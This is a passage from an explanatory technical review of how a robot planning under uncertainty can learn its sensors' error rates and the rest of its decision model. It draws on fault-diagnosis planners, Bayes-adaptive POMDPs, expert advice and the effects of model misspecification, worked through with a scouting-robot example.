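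The counts would be the same if every camera were usually wrong and the labels "gunman" and "empty" were swapped, so the robot has to assume that its cameras do better than chance. It also makes a riskier assumption, that the cameras' errors are independent. If smoke makes A and B misread the same buildings, their agreement makes both look reliable, and the robot blames C for contradicting them. In the extreme case, where A and B always give identical readings, the method can treat both as perfect and attribute every disagreement to errors by C.

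Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can suffice if both are used in two populations with different rates of disease. A robot could compare its cameras in the same way, using a quiet town and a dangerous one. Suppose it assumes that A is perfect. B would then appear to catch 81% of gunmen in the dangerous town, where 30% of buildings hold gunmen, but only 64% in the quiet town, where 10% do. From this inconsistency, the robot can infer that A makes errors too. This reasoning requires the cameras to have the same error rates in both towns, so it fails if the dangerous town is also smokier.

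All these methods need a lot of data. In a single town of 15 buildings, the standard error on a 32% alarm rate is 12 percentage points, and the rarer patterns may not occur at all.

The scouting robot also lacks three sensors for the same threat. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues gave it a camera that could not detect gunmen, to see how people responded to its mistakes. Its chemical sensor could not detect them either. Its microphone could give a hint, and in one sample explanation the robot reports a suspicious conversation but no gunmen on camera. But a gunman may keep quiet, and unarmed people may have suspicious conversations. At best, the robot has one good sensor and one weak sensor for gunmen, which gives it two fewer frequencies than it needs.

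### A teammate's report as another sensor

The missing witness could be the teammate. Suppose that the camera reads "clear" and the teammate reports a gunman. The robot can treat the report as a reading from another sensor with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. If people report 99% of real gunmen and make a false report in 1% of empty buildings, then

P(camera missed a gunman) = (0.30 × 0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

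If people report 95% of real gunmen and make false reports in 5% of empty buildings, the probability that the camera was wrong falls to 30%. The robot then thinks the person is more likely to be wrong than the camera, because the two are equally accurate in this example and most buildings are empty.

The robot can account for this doubt in its estimate of the miss rate by adding a fraction of a miss instead of a whole one. A confirmed miss would raise the earlier Beta estimate from 5% to 9.5%. A report that the robot considers 69% likely to be right would raise it only to about 8.2%, and one it considers 30% likely would raise it to about 6.4%.

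The calculation is partly circular, because the robot uses its current estimate of the camera's reliability to judge evidence against the camera. The more it overrates the camera, the less it learns from people who point out the camera's mistakes. For example, if the true miss rate is 30% but the robot's model still uses 5%, then with the less reliable teammate the robot calculates a 30% probability of a miss, when the correct figure is 72%.

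If a second teammate with the same 5% error rates independently reports the gunman, the probability of a miss rises from 30% to 89%. The second report isn't independent if the two teammates have just talked to each other, or if the second looked less carefully after hearing the robot say "safe". It would therefore be better to collect the report before the robot gives its verdict.

The robot could also estimate its teammate's error rates by including the teammate as an observer in Dawid and Skene's method. But then each time it attributes a disagreement to the teammate's error, it gives less weight to their next report. This becomes a safety problem if the teammate is also responsible for correcting the robot.

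### Readings that nobody checks

The robot learns what the teammate found in a building only if someone tells it. Otherwise its only evidence is an injury, and a teammate in protective gear does not get injured. The robot's advice then determines which readings can be checked. A teammate who always follows the advice wears gear after every "danger" reading, so an injury can reveal an error only in a "clear" reading.

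In the running example, the robot would record alarms in 32% of buildings and injuries in 1.5%. It would record the same figures in a town where only 5% of buildings hold gunmen and the camera has a 30% miss rate and a 30% false-alarm rate. An alarm means an 89% chance of danger in the original town, so the gear is worth wearing, but only an 11% chance in the safer town. That is below the threshold of 22%, so wearing the gear there wastes about 20 seconds per alarm. The robot could go on wrongly advising people to wear it indefinitely, because it never finds out which alarms are false.

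The problem gets worse when the robot loses confidence in its camera, because it then advises gear everywhere. Injuries stop, so the robot can no longer use them to tell whether the camera has recovered.

People who ignore the robot's advice sometimes check it by accident, but they don't choose at random when to ignore it. Wang and colleagues found that some participants ignored the robot precisely when it was wrong. When it wrongly declared a building safe, they put on the gear and avoided injury, so a robot that learned only from injuries would not have recorded its mistake.

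The simplest remedy is for the teammate to report what they find in every building, including those they enter in gear. If they only have time for some reports, they should choose the buildings at random. The robot can then correct for the missing reports, for example by counting each report ten times if the teammate checks one alarm in ten.

Reporting only surprises would distort the record. In 100 buildings, the camera with a 5% miss rate detects 28.5 gunmen on average and misses 1.5. If the teammate reported every miss but only one detection in ten, the camera would appear to miss 34% of gunmen.

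### Testing the suspect part

A robot can also gather evidence by testing its sensor. The teammate could stand in front of the camera with a dummy weapon, so that the robot knows the correct reading. The robot would learn as much from a miss in this test as from a miss in the field, but nobody would get hurt. Twenty tests would produce one miss on average if the miss rate were 5% and six if it were 30%.

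Deliberate tests matter because ordinary operation can leave two faults indistinguishable. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the example of a machine with two controls. In one model both work normally, and in the other the second control has half its normal strength. If the machine uses only the first control, both models predict the same measurements, so collecting more data won't show which is correct.

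Kong and colleagues measure how hard a fault is to identify by the gap between the measurements the true model predicts and those its closest rival predicts, relative to the noise. If the average gap is zero, the machine has to act differently to identify the fault. For the scouting camera, the gap is nearly zero on a street of empty buildings, because a dead camera and a working one give nearly the same readings there.

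A test uses time or fuel, so the robot must decide when to run one. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a standard problem in which an agent must choose between two doors. One hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. If the agent opens a door without listening, it loses 45 on average. After listening once, it still loses 6.5 on average by opening the door more likely to hide the treasure. If it listens twice and hears the same answer, it gains 6.7 on average. A POMDP planner makes this calculation automatically and chooses to gather information only when doing so is likely to improve a later decision.

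#### Finding a fault on a collision course

Finding the fault can be so urgent for a damaged spacecraft that it becomes the goal. *s-FEAST* (Ragan, Riviere and colleagues, 2024) provides a planner that chooses test actions to find the fault, and *Planning for an Uncertain Future* (Ragan, 2025) describes the planner's design and experiments in detail.

The planner starts with a list of possible faults in the thrusters and sensors, and gives each a probability. For each fault, it runs a separate Kalman filter that estimates the spacecraft's position assuming that fault has occurred. When a new measurement arrives, the faults whose filters predicted it well become more probable.

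Firing a second thruster can help a spacecraft tell whether its position sensor or its first thruster is broken. If it fires the first thruster and the position reading does not change, either could be broken. If it then fires the second thruster and the reading changes, the sensor works and the first thruster is probably broken.

To choose the next action, the planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and measurements. It scores each resulting belief by adding the squares of the fault probabilities. The score is 0.025 when 40 faults are equally likely and rises to 1 when one fault is certain.

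Some informative actions would cause a collision, so the planner also requires at least a 90% chance of safety at every step. It estimates this chance conservatively from a sample of possible positions. The planner gives a bonus only for safe steps. If it looks four steps ahead, a safe sequence scores at least 3.2 and a sequence with an unsafe step scores at most 3, so the planner always prefers a safe sequence, however informative the unsafe one is.

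Ragan tested the method on a robot that floats on air bearings above a very flat floor, which imitates the motion of a spacecraft. The robot was heading for a model comet, and both thrusters it needed for braking had failed. It had 0.78 seconds to plan each action, enough for about 85 simulations. It identified the fault, turned and avoided the comet. When the robot used an earlier version of the planner that sought information without considering safety, it crashed.

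The simulations compared s-FEAST with four alternatives, with 1,000 runs per scenario. Two of them, a control barrier function and sequential convex programming, are established ways to keep a machine within safe limits, and here they acted as if the most likely fault were certain. The greedy method looked for the most informative safe action one step ahead. The table gives the share of runs in which the spacecraft stayed safe throughout when it started on a collision course:

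| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters 80% weaker, forward thrusters stuck on at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulations per action | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulations per action | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Control barrier function | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Sequential convex programming | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Greedy information-seeking | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random actions | 0.4% | 0.5% |

When the spacecraft started at rest near an obstacle, random actions and greedy information-seeking identified faults about as well as s-FEAST, but kept the spacecraft safe in only about 17% of runs. The two established safety methods identified the fault in only about 20% of runs, because they barely acted until danger was close. In earlier tests without obstacles, planned actions beat random ones by a wider margin when measurements were noisy.

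According to Caltech's *New approach to autonomous vehicle safety*, the team also successfully adapted the method to a ground vehicle. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the machine. In the hardware tests, Ragan had to calibrate for the small amount of friction that remained. The method also needs a few minutes to act, so it cannot help if the robot must recover within seconds.

#### Faults in vision, and faults nobody listed

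Hadaegh and Chung, two of the s-FEAST researchers, have since worked on a similar method for vision systems. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* addresses the problem that different faults can trigger the same warning. A low count of feature points could mean a damaged camera or a blank wall. For each possible fault, the method predicts what the warning tests would show after a given movement. It then searches for movements that would best distinguish the faults, with a penalty for straying far from the planned path. If the robot turns towards a textured surface and the count recovers, the blank wall probably caused the warning.

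In the demonstration, a space robot rotated to distinguish sensor damage from moving scenes and poor viewing conditions. The method assumes only one fault is present at a time, and engineers need controlled experiments to learn how each fault affects the tests.

Both planners choose from a list of faults, so an unlisted fault may lead them to a confident but wrong diagnosis. Kong and colleagues let their system answer "none of these". Before updating its beliefs, the system checks whether recent measurements are statistically plausible under each fault model and rejects the models that fail. If it rejects them all, it resets them to equal probabilities before answering "none of these", in case the rejection was a fluke. With a 5% significance level, the system will sometimes reject the correct model by chance, but a lower level would let more wrong models through. In simulations of two connected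 water tanks and a Mars satellite, choosing test actions led to fewer failures and shorter delays than passive observation.

The same check would catch the dirty lens that a simple fault variable does not. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the camera is dead or that it is healthy and misses 5% of targets, and the camera misses 6 of 20 dummy targets. A dead camera could not have detected the other 14, and a healthy one would miss six or more in only about one in 3,000 such trials. The robot should then reject both possibilities and ask someone to inspect the camera.

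## How can a robot learn the rest of its decision model?

The scouting robot's decision model includes its sensor's error rates, but also assumptions about its teammate, such as how often a warning leads them to put on protective gear. If these assumptions are wrong, the robot can give bad advice even with a perfect camera. It can learn such probabilities through *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which it repeatedly acts, observes the result, updates its model and uses it to plan again.

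### Learning a model or learning a policy

A robot can also learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, directly from experience. A scout that learned this way would try both declarations after each kind of reading and repeat whichever tended to end in a good mission, without ever estimating a miss rate. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) compares the two approaches and reports some evidence that learning a model gives better results with less data. Learning a policy may be more efficient when good policies follow simpler patterns than the world does, though researchers disagree about this.

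The amount of data matters for a scout because its mistakes injure people. An explicit model also contains numbers that an overseer can inspect, and the robot can keep most of them when one component changes. Atrash and Pineau's *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters* gives the example of a voice-controlled wheelchair that gets a new microphone and can adjust its model without discarding what it has already learned.

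### Counting outcomes

Learning a model is easy if the robot can see everything that happens. Suppose that after a warning the teammate wears the gear, enters without it or asks for a second scan. The designers expect these outcomes after 80%, 10% and 10% of warnings, and express this as *Dirichlet counts* of 8, 1 and 1, which work like the Beta counts for a miss rate. Over the next ten warnings, the teammate wears the gear four times and enters without it six times. Adding these to the counts gives 12, 7 and 1, so the robot now expects the teammate to enter without the gear after 7 ÷ 20 = 35% of warnings. It should therefore plan for its warnings to prevent fewer injuries than it had assumed.

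The same rule works for every transition in the model. If φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action *a* in state *s* has led to state *s′*, including the designers' starting counts, then

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) ÷ Σ φ(s, a, s″)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s″*. The observation function has its own counts, ψ, and the probability of each reading is again its count divided by the total for that state and action.

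Most researchers in this field have the robot learn only these two functions and leave the rewards as the designers set them. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that designers usually know what they want the robot to achieve but find the dynamics of the world hard to specify. A robot can also use the same method to learn unknown rewards, by treating them as further parameters to estimate.

### What changes when the states are hidden

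The scout cannot count misses directly, because it does not know which "clear" readings were misses. In *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) dealt with this by adding the counts to the hidden state. The hidden state of a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP* contains the physical state *s* and both sets of counts, φ and ψ, and the robot keeps a belief over all three. Learning the model then becomes a belief update in a larger POMDP whose rules the designers do know.

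The cost of this step shows up after a single reading. Suppose the scout's camera starts with 1 miss and 19 detections for gunmen, and 1 false alarm and 19 correct "clear" readings for empty buildings. Gunmen occupy 30% of buildings. The camera reads "clear", and nobody checks. There are two possible histories:

| What was in the building | Probability | New count | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
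| A gunman | 2.2% | One more miss | 9.5% |
| Nobody | 97.8% | One more correct "clear" | 5.0% |

The robot has to keep both rows. Its estimate of the miss rate, averaged over them, rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. The next reading splits each row in two, so after 15 buildings there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible histories. In this simple task, many histories share the same counts, so the robot can merge them. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) shows that, in general, the exact belief is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, with one component for every possible sequence of states, weighted by how likely that sequence is.

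Planning is even harder, because the robot must consider how its counts might change in every possible future. Ross and colleagues proved that if the counts stop growing at some limit, the problem becomes finite and its value can be made as close as desired to that of the full problem. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, even the finite version is very large in practice. The resulting plan balances learning the model, finding out the current state and collecting rewards.

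### An approximate method, step by step

*Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) replaces the exact mixture with a sample and the exact plan with simulations.

1. The robot starts with a set of *particles*, 1,000 by default in their experiments. Each particle is one complete guess about the hidden state, consisting of a physical state and a full set of counts.
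2. To plan, the robot picks a particle at random, copies it and simulates a possible future from it. It records the results in a tree that branches with each action and observation. At each branch it chooses the action with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log(*N* + 1) ÷ *n*), where *Q* is the action's average return so far, *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times it has tried the action there and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
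3. The copied counts determine the probabilities of the next state and observation. After each simulated step, the robot adds one to the matching count in the copy, so the simulation includes what the robot would learn.
4. When a simulation leaves the known part of the tree, the robot completes it with random actions and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it carries out the action with the highest average.
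5. The robot receives a real observation and builds a new set of particles. It repeatedly picks an old particle, simulates the action it has just taken, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It stops when it again has 1,000.

The fifth step is where the robot learns. Particles whose counts made the real observation likely survive more often than the others.

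Copying the counts is slow in large problems, so Katt and colleagues added several shortcuts. One draws a single set of probabilities from the counts at the start of each simulation and keeps it fixed throughout. The simulated robot then doesn't update the counts, but they prove that the plan still converges to the same solution with enough simulations. The basic method took more than four seconds to run 1,000 simulations with 200,000 counts. With the shortcuts combined, it could handle up to five million counts in under five seconds.

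### A tiger and doubtful hearing

The two-door tiger problem shows how a robot can learn about a sensor without ever finding out the right answer. The rewards are the same as before and the agent's hearing is still right 85% of the time, but now the agent does not know this. Katt and colleagues gave their agent starting counts of 5 correct sounds and 3 incorrect ones, so it initially expects its hearing to be right 62.5% of the time.

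In half of the initial particles, the tiger is on the left. Each sound adds to the "correct" count in the particles that agree with it and to the "incorrect" count in the others. Applying the update by hand gives these results:

| Sounds heard | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Counts if it is on the left | Counts if it is on the right | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 to 3 | 5 to 3 | 62.5% |
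| Left | 62.5% | 6 to 3 | 5 to 4 | 62.5% |
| Left, left | 71% | 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 | 64% |
| Left, left, left | 78% | 8 to 3 | 5 to 6 | 67% |
| Left, right | 50% | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

The agent can't learn about its hearing from the first sound, because it has nothing to compare it with. From the second sound onwards, it raises its estimate of its hearing's accuracy if the sounds agree and lowers it if they differ. After three matching sounds, an agent certain that its hearing is 62.5% accurate would be 82% sure where the tiger is. The learning agent is less sure, because its counts of 5 and 3 imply a 23% chance that its hearing is worse than a coin toss, in which case matching sounds would probably point to the wrong door.

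An agent that learns only from sounds can never fully resolve this doubt. What it hears would be equally consistent whether its hearing was right or wrong 85% of the time, so only the starting counts favour the first explanation. Katt and colleagues caution that the agent's belief about the true counts might not converge, even though those counts will in time reflect the true probabilities.

A wrong estimate of hearing accuracy lowers an agent's reward, and here overestimating lowers it far more than underestimating. Suppose the true accuracy is 85%, there is no time limit, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. An agent that knows its accuracy should wait until one side leads by three sounds, and it earns 5.2 per episode on average. An agent convinced that its accuracy is 62.5% would wait for a lead of four, so it listens more than it needs to and earns 4.2. An agent convinced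 that its accuracy is 99.5% would open a door after one sound and lose 7.5 on average.

Overconfidence is also harder to correct. The overconfident agent hears only one sound per episode, and it can't tell from one sound how accurate its hearing is. Unless it also learns from what it finds behind the door, it will repeat the mistake indefinitely.

#### When a test is worth the time

Listening a second time would reduce the overconfident agent's reward by only 1, and doing so over many episodes could reveal the problem. A planner that includes the counts in its state can take this into account if its prior leaves some room for doubt and it plans far enough ahead. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because listening again is one of the available actions and some of the simulated futures that follow it include better-informed decisions.

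In the scouting task, there was a 29% chance that the camera was dead after one confirmed miss. Suppose the teammate can test it with a dummy weapon in 20 seconds. If the camera is dead, relying on it loses an average of 54 seconds per building, while wearing gear everywhere loses 40. Discovering a dead camera therefore saves 14 seconds per building, which gives an expected saving of about 4.1 seconds at a 29% probability. However, a working camera misses the dummy 5% of the time, and the robot would then advise wearing gear in every building unnecessarily. This reduces the expected saving by about 0.9 seconds per building.

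The test therefore saves roughly 3.2 seconds for each building still to search, so it saves more time than it takes if at least seven remain. The robot should skip it near the end of the mission. This calculation overstates the benefit somewhat, since the robot might learn the camera's condition from later readings anyway.

### Learning curves from simulation

Katt and colleagues let their tiger agent learn for 100 episodes and averaged the returns over 10,000 runs. The agent improved over time with every version of the method, and all versions did about equally well when given the same number of simulations per action. Most versions came close to the best possible performance with about half a second of planning per action.

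Katt and colleagues' second problem was more realistic. An agent maintains a network of computers that can fail without notice, and it can check a machine, reboot it or do nothing. The agent knew how reliable the checks were but had to learn how often machines change state. Its starting probabilities were off by 0.15 in either direction, and its returns again rose with experience. Even a network of six computers requires 55,744 counts, which makes the problem too large for an earlier planner that examines every possible future to a fixed depth.

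The number of counts grows quickly because the agent keeps a separate entry for every complete state, even if most of the details are irrelevant. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, describe an agent that also learns which features of the state affect which others. They compared it with the earlier, table-based agent on three problems in which the starting model was wrong:

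| Problem | Starting belief | Truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with seven irrelevant features | Hearing is right 60% of the time | 85% | The table-based agent had not learned the model after 400 episodes |
| Plane avoiding a moving obstacle | The obstacle stays put 90% of the time | 50% | The new agent did best, but none had finished learning after 500 episodes |
| Grid with hidden traps | Every move succeeds 95% of the time | 15% on trap squares | The new agent converged in under 200 episodes, the table-based one not within 500 |

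Adding seven irrelevant yes-or-no features to the tiger problem increases the number of states from two to 256. The table-based agent has to learn its hearing accuracy separately for each state, so it learns almost nothing from each sound about its accuracy in the other states.

When a robot also learns the structure of its model, its particles can all end up with the same wrong structure. In some runs of the tiger problem, every surviving particle held a model in which sounds did not depend on the tiger's position. The agent then opened doors at random, for an expected return of −45, and average performance fell as training went on. Katt and colleagues prevented this by occasionally generating new particles from the full record of actions and observations. The agent needed that record because it could not have recovered from its current particles alone.

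### A robot that learned its colleagues' habits

All these results come from simulations, where an agent can fail hundreds of times without doing any damage. In *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), Nguyen, Katt and colleagues let a physical robot learn in front of people. A small wheeled robot brought tools from a tool room, where a second robot with an arm loaded them into the first robot's basket.

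In the first task, one worker needed three tools in an order the robot did not know. In the second, two workers needed the tools in a known order, and the robot had to discover which worker was faster. The researchers ran each task five times, with 10 episodes per run in the first and 20 in the second.

After three episodes of the first task, the robot almost matched a planner with the true model. It began by collecting all three tools and delivering them together, which was safe but slow. In the second episode it delivered two tools and went back for the last one. By the third episode it fetched one tool at a time in the right order, which was optimal. In the second task it matched the planner with the true model within ten episodes and learned to serve the faster worker first.

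The robot had a simulator of its own movements and could observe its own position, and the designers supplied the rewards and a correct observation function. Only the people's behaviour was uncertain. The prior gave equal weight to six possible tool orders, or six combinations of working speeds, one of which was always correct. The robot may therefore have been choosing between prepared possibilities more than learning from scratch. That is still useful, and often realistic for a robot that joins a well-understood workplace.

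Each particle carried the weights of small neural networks instead of counts, and the robot adjusted these weights after every step. The robot needed about 2.5 seconds to plan each action, which Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest training a faster system to imitate the planner's choices.

They also compared the method in simulation with standard learning systems that lacked its prior knowledge. On the first task, DreamerV2 needed about 1,000 episodes to reach the level their method reached in five. On the second, it needed about 2,500 to match what their method reached in ten. DreamerV2 also learns a model of the world, so the gap probably comes more from the prior knowledge than from having a model.

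Nguyen and colleagues ran the test closest to the scouting robot's problem only in simulation. They made the simulated robot's perception of the tools in its basket correct 85% of the time, but trained its prior as if the figure were 50%. The method still learned from fewer episodes than the two best alternatives. They did not test whether a physical robot can learn its colleagues' habits and its own sensor errors at the same time.

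### Other ways to obtain the numbers

#### Fitting a model to past data

The *Baum-Welch algorithm* is a counterpart to Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm for states that change over time. It estimates transition probabilities as well as error rates. Atrash and Pineau write that researchers used it in the 1990s to train the navigation model of a robot called Xavier, and that it tends to need large amounts of data, especially for complex models.

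EM produces one best-fitting model, with no indication of how uncertain each number is. A planner that receives only this model has no reason to test a sensor, because the model represents no uncertainty that a test could reduce. In their factored-model paper, Katt and colleagues likewise say that a main drawback of such methods is that they do not address when an agent should explore.

#### Asking an expert

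A person can sometimes supply what the robot cannot observe. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe robots that ask for the true state, for the best action, or for confirmation of an action they already favour. A robot that is told the true state can learn by simple counting, but in many tasks nobody can tell it the state. People usually find it easier to say which action they would have taken.

Atrash and Pineau used such advice to teach a simulated wheelchair interface how often it misheard commands. The interface could choose between six movements and a request for clarification. It kept 20 candidate models, each with a different observation function, and asked the expert for the correct action at every step. When a candidate would have led to the same action as the expert's, the interface shifted the Dirichlet counts towards that candidate's observation probabilities. Every 1,000 steps,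 the researchers replaced the three least likely candidates with new ones drawn from the updated counts.

Over time the candidates agreed with the expert more often. They did better than a classifier that learned the policy directly from the last two or four exchanges and couldn't determine how many past exchanges mattered. However, the "expert" was a hand-built POMDP that answered thousands of questions, and a person in a wheelchair would get tired answering that many.

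Another limitation is that the learned observation function may not match the expert's, because, as Atrash and Pineau point out, different observation functions can lead to the same policy. If the scouting robot learned this way, it could give good advice while reporting the wrong miss rate for its camera.

#### Using a classifier's test results

Many sensors use a classifier to produce their output, and engineers usually know how it performed on labelled examples. They record this in a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Dividing each entry by its row total gives the probability of each answer in each state, which is what an observation function contains. The undivided entries can serve as Dirichlet counts, so the robot is less certain of these probabilities when the classifier was tested on fewer examples.

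Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024) estimated the observation function first and then the transitions in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*. In their simulated game, a person and a robot put out forest fires, and a controller decides when the robot should drive itself. The hidden state is whether the team is performing well, which classifiers estimated from heart activity, eye movements and actions on the interface. The data came from 72 missions by 18 people. The researchers trained the classifiers on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the missions and took the observation function from the resulting confusion matrices. They then used EM to estimate the transitions from the middle half.

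To allow for errors in the model, they drew 10,000 alternative models and chose the policy with the best median result across them. With 26 new participants, teams put out an average of 23.4 fires under this policy, significantly more than the 17.9 they put out when the controller switched at random. But a policy that treated the classifiers' answers as correct averaged 22.7, which was not significantly different from the POMDP policy's result. The experiment therefore supports learning a controller from data more clearly than it supports modelling the classifiers' errors.

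The confusion matrices did not transfer well to new participants. For almost every state, the classifiers' error rates differed significantly from those on the original test data. The labels were also rough, since the researchers treated every moment of a low-scoring mission as poor performance. An observation function built this way describes the people and conditions in the test set, so a robot that works with other people or in other conditions should treat it as a starting estimate.

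### How much the starting model matters

Every method here depends on what the designers supply. Ross and colleagues explain that enough data will usually overcome a poor prior if the prior gives some probability to values near the truth, but the robot will need far more experience. They suggest basing priors on existing knowledge, such as the accuracy ranges that manufacturers publish for their sensors.

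Better planning does not compensate for an inaccurate prior. When Katt and colleagues compared planners on the six-computer network in their Monte Carlo tree search paper, they gave the agent an accurate model from the start. With the inaccurate model, they explain, the planners converge on the best policy under the agent's beliefs, so more computing time brings the agent closer to a policy that is not the best one for the actual network.

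Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data the robot collects. Ross and colleagues note that several models can explain the observations equally well, and that any of them will do for predicting future observations. The choice between them can still matter for choosing actions, as it did when several explanations fitted the scout's alarm rate but called for different advice.

The designers must usually choose the list of states as well. Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) tried to relax this requirement in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*. They recorded people's movements in a driving simulator and used a statistical method to infer how many distinct behaviours, such as turning the wheel or answering a phone, the recordings contained. Each behaviour became a state of the model.

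They also give an amount of training data that is enough for the policy computed from the learned model to perform almost as well as the best possible one, with a probability that the designers choose in advance. But their definition of a nearly correct model allows errors only in the transition probabilities. The rewards and the observation function must match the true ones exactly, so the guarantee would not cover a scouting robot that has the wrong miss rate for its camera.

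## When does learning from errors make the model worse?

Learning from mistakes can leave a robot with a worse model than the one its designers gave it. The robot may count a single cause more than once because it produced several errors, or its model may be unable to represent the true explanation. The robot may also stop collecting evidence, or receive false evidence. The scouting camera can illustrate all four problems. As before, 30% of buildings hold gunmen, and a healthy camera has miss and false-alarm rates of 5%. The initial probability that the camera is dead is 2%, and the robot advises gear when the probability of danger passes about 22%.

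### Three misses in a dark street

Suppose the camera misses three gunmen in one unlit street. A robot that treats the misses as independent becomes 99% sure that the camera is dead, so it advises gear in every remaining building. But if darkness caused all three misses, they are little more evidence of a fault than a single miss, which leaves a 29% chance of a fault. In the next street, which is lit, a team that trusted the camera would lose an average of 15.5 seconds per building instead of 40. Over ten buildings, the mistaken revision would lose the team about four minutes.

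The robot can avoid this double counting if its model includes the lighting. Suppose 4% of streets are dark, a healthy camera detects nothing there, and it misses about 1% of gunmen elsewhere, so its overall miss rate is still 5%. A healthy camera then has about a 4% chance of missing three gunmen in the same street, compared with one in 8,000 if the misses were independent. Therefore

P(dead | three misses in one street) = (0.02 × 1) ÷ (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.04) ≈ 34%

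This robot is more cautious in the dark street and less cautious elsewhere. After the first miss, it estimates a 27% chance of danger when the camera reads "clear" in that street. It advises gear there because the camera is probably useless in that street whether or not it is broken. In the next street the estimated chance of danger is 14%, so the robot relies on the camera again. If the camera is broken and misses a danger there too, the robot would raise its probability of a fault to 91%.

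People can make a similar mistake about streaks. *Mislearning from censored data* (He, 2022) analyses people who learn from the records of predecessors who stopped searching once they found something good enough. Those records contain bad streaks but no good ones. People who wrongly expect bad luck to reverse underestimate how often bad streaks occur by chance, so they become too pessimistic. A robot that assumes its misses are independent also underestimates how often they cluster.

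### A model with no room for the real fault

Suppose the designers fixed both of the camera's error rates at 5% and let the robot learn only the share of buildings that hold gunmen. Then the lens gets dirty and the true miss rate rises to 30%. The robot has to explain what it sees with the one number that it can change, and the result depends on which evidence it uses:

| Evidence the robot learns from | Estimated share of buildings with gunmen (truth: 30%) | Estimated danger after "clear" (truth: 12%) |
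|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate only | 22% | 1.4% |
| Injuries after "safe" verdicts only | 72% | 12% |
| Alarms and injuries together | 31% | 2.3% |

A dirty camera raises fewer alarms, so a robot that only counts alarms concludes that the town is safer. If it only looks at how often its "safe" verdicts end in injury, it concludes that the town is full of gunmen. Its estimate of the danger after a "clear" reading is then correct, but for the wrong reason. If engineers cleaned the lens, the danger would drop to 2.2%, but the robot would still put it at 12%. If the robot uses both kinds of evidence, the missing alarms and the extra injuries almost cancel out, and it keeps underestimating the danger by a factor of five.

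More data would not solve this. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner with a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explain that these are the values closest to the truth as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

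KL = Σ q(y) log[q(y) ÷ q_θ(y)]

Here *q*(*y*) is the true probability of an observation *y*, and *q*_θ(*y*) is the probability that the model gives it when its parameter is θ. The divergence is zero if the model gives every observation its true probability. It is large if the model gives a probability near zero to observations that happen often.

The model with the smallest divergence may not be the one whose miss rate is nearest the true rate. Suppose the designers give the camera two settings, "healthy" with a 5% miss rate and "damaged" with a 65% miss rate, and the true rate is again 30%. The divergence is 0.32 for the healthy setting and 0.25 for the damaged one, so the robot settles on 65%, even though 5% is nearer to 30%. After 30 misses in 100 encounters with gunmen, the record is over 1,000 times as probable under the damaged setting.

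With a 65% miss rate, a "clear" reading would leave a 22.7% chance of danger, just above the threshold, so the robot advises gear everywhere. This adds 40 seconds per building, while relying on the dirty camera would add only 26. The original 5% figure was also wrong, but it led to better advice.

The robot also becomes very confident in the wrong setting, because the probability it gives to worse-fitting alternatives shrinks exponentially as it collects more data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much more flexible models, so flexibility alone does not guarantee that a learner finds the truth.

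If two wrong models fit equally well, the learner may never settle on one. Esponda and Pouzo use Berk's example of a fair coin and a learner who thinks it must land heads either 25% or 75% of the time. The learner's beliefs swing forever between near certainty in one rate and near certainty in the other. The same would happen to a robot whose camera misses half the gunmen if the robot considered only miss rates of 25% and 75%. Its advice would keep changing too, because only the 75% rate justifies wearing gear after a "clear" reading.

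#### When the wrong model chooses its own data

The robot's actions affect which data it sees, and therefore which wrong model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with an overconfident worker. Output depends on the sum of the worker's ability and effort, multiplied by the return to effort. The worker overestimates their ability and never questions that estimate, but learns about the return.

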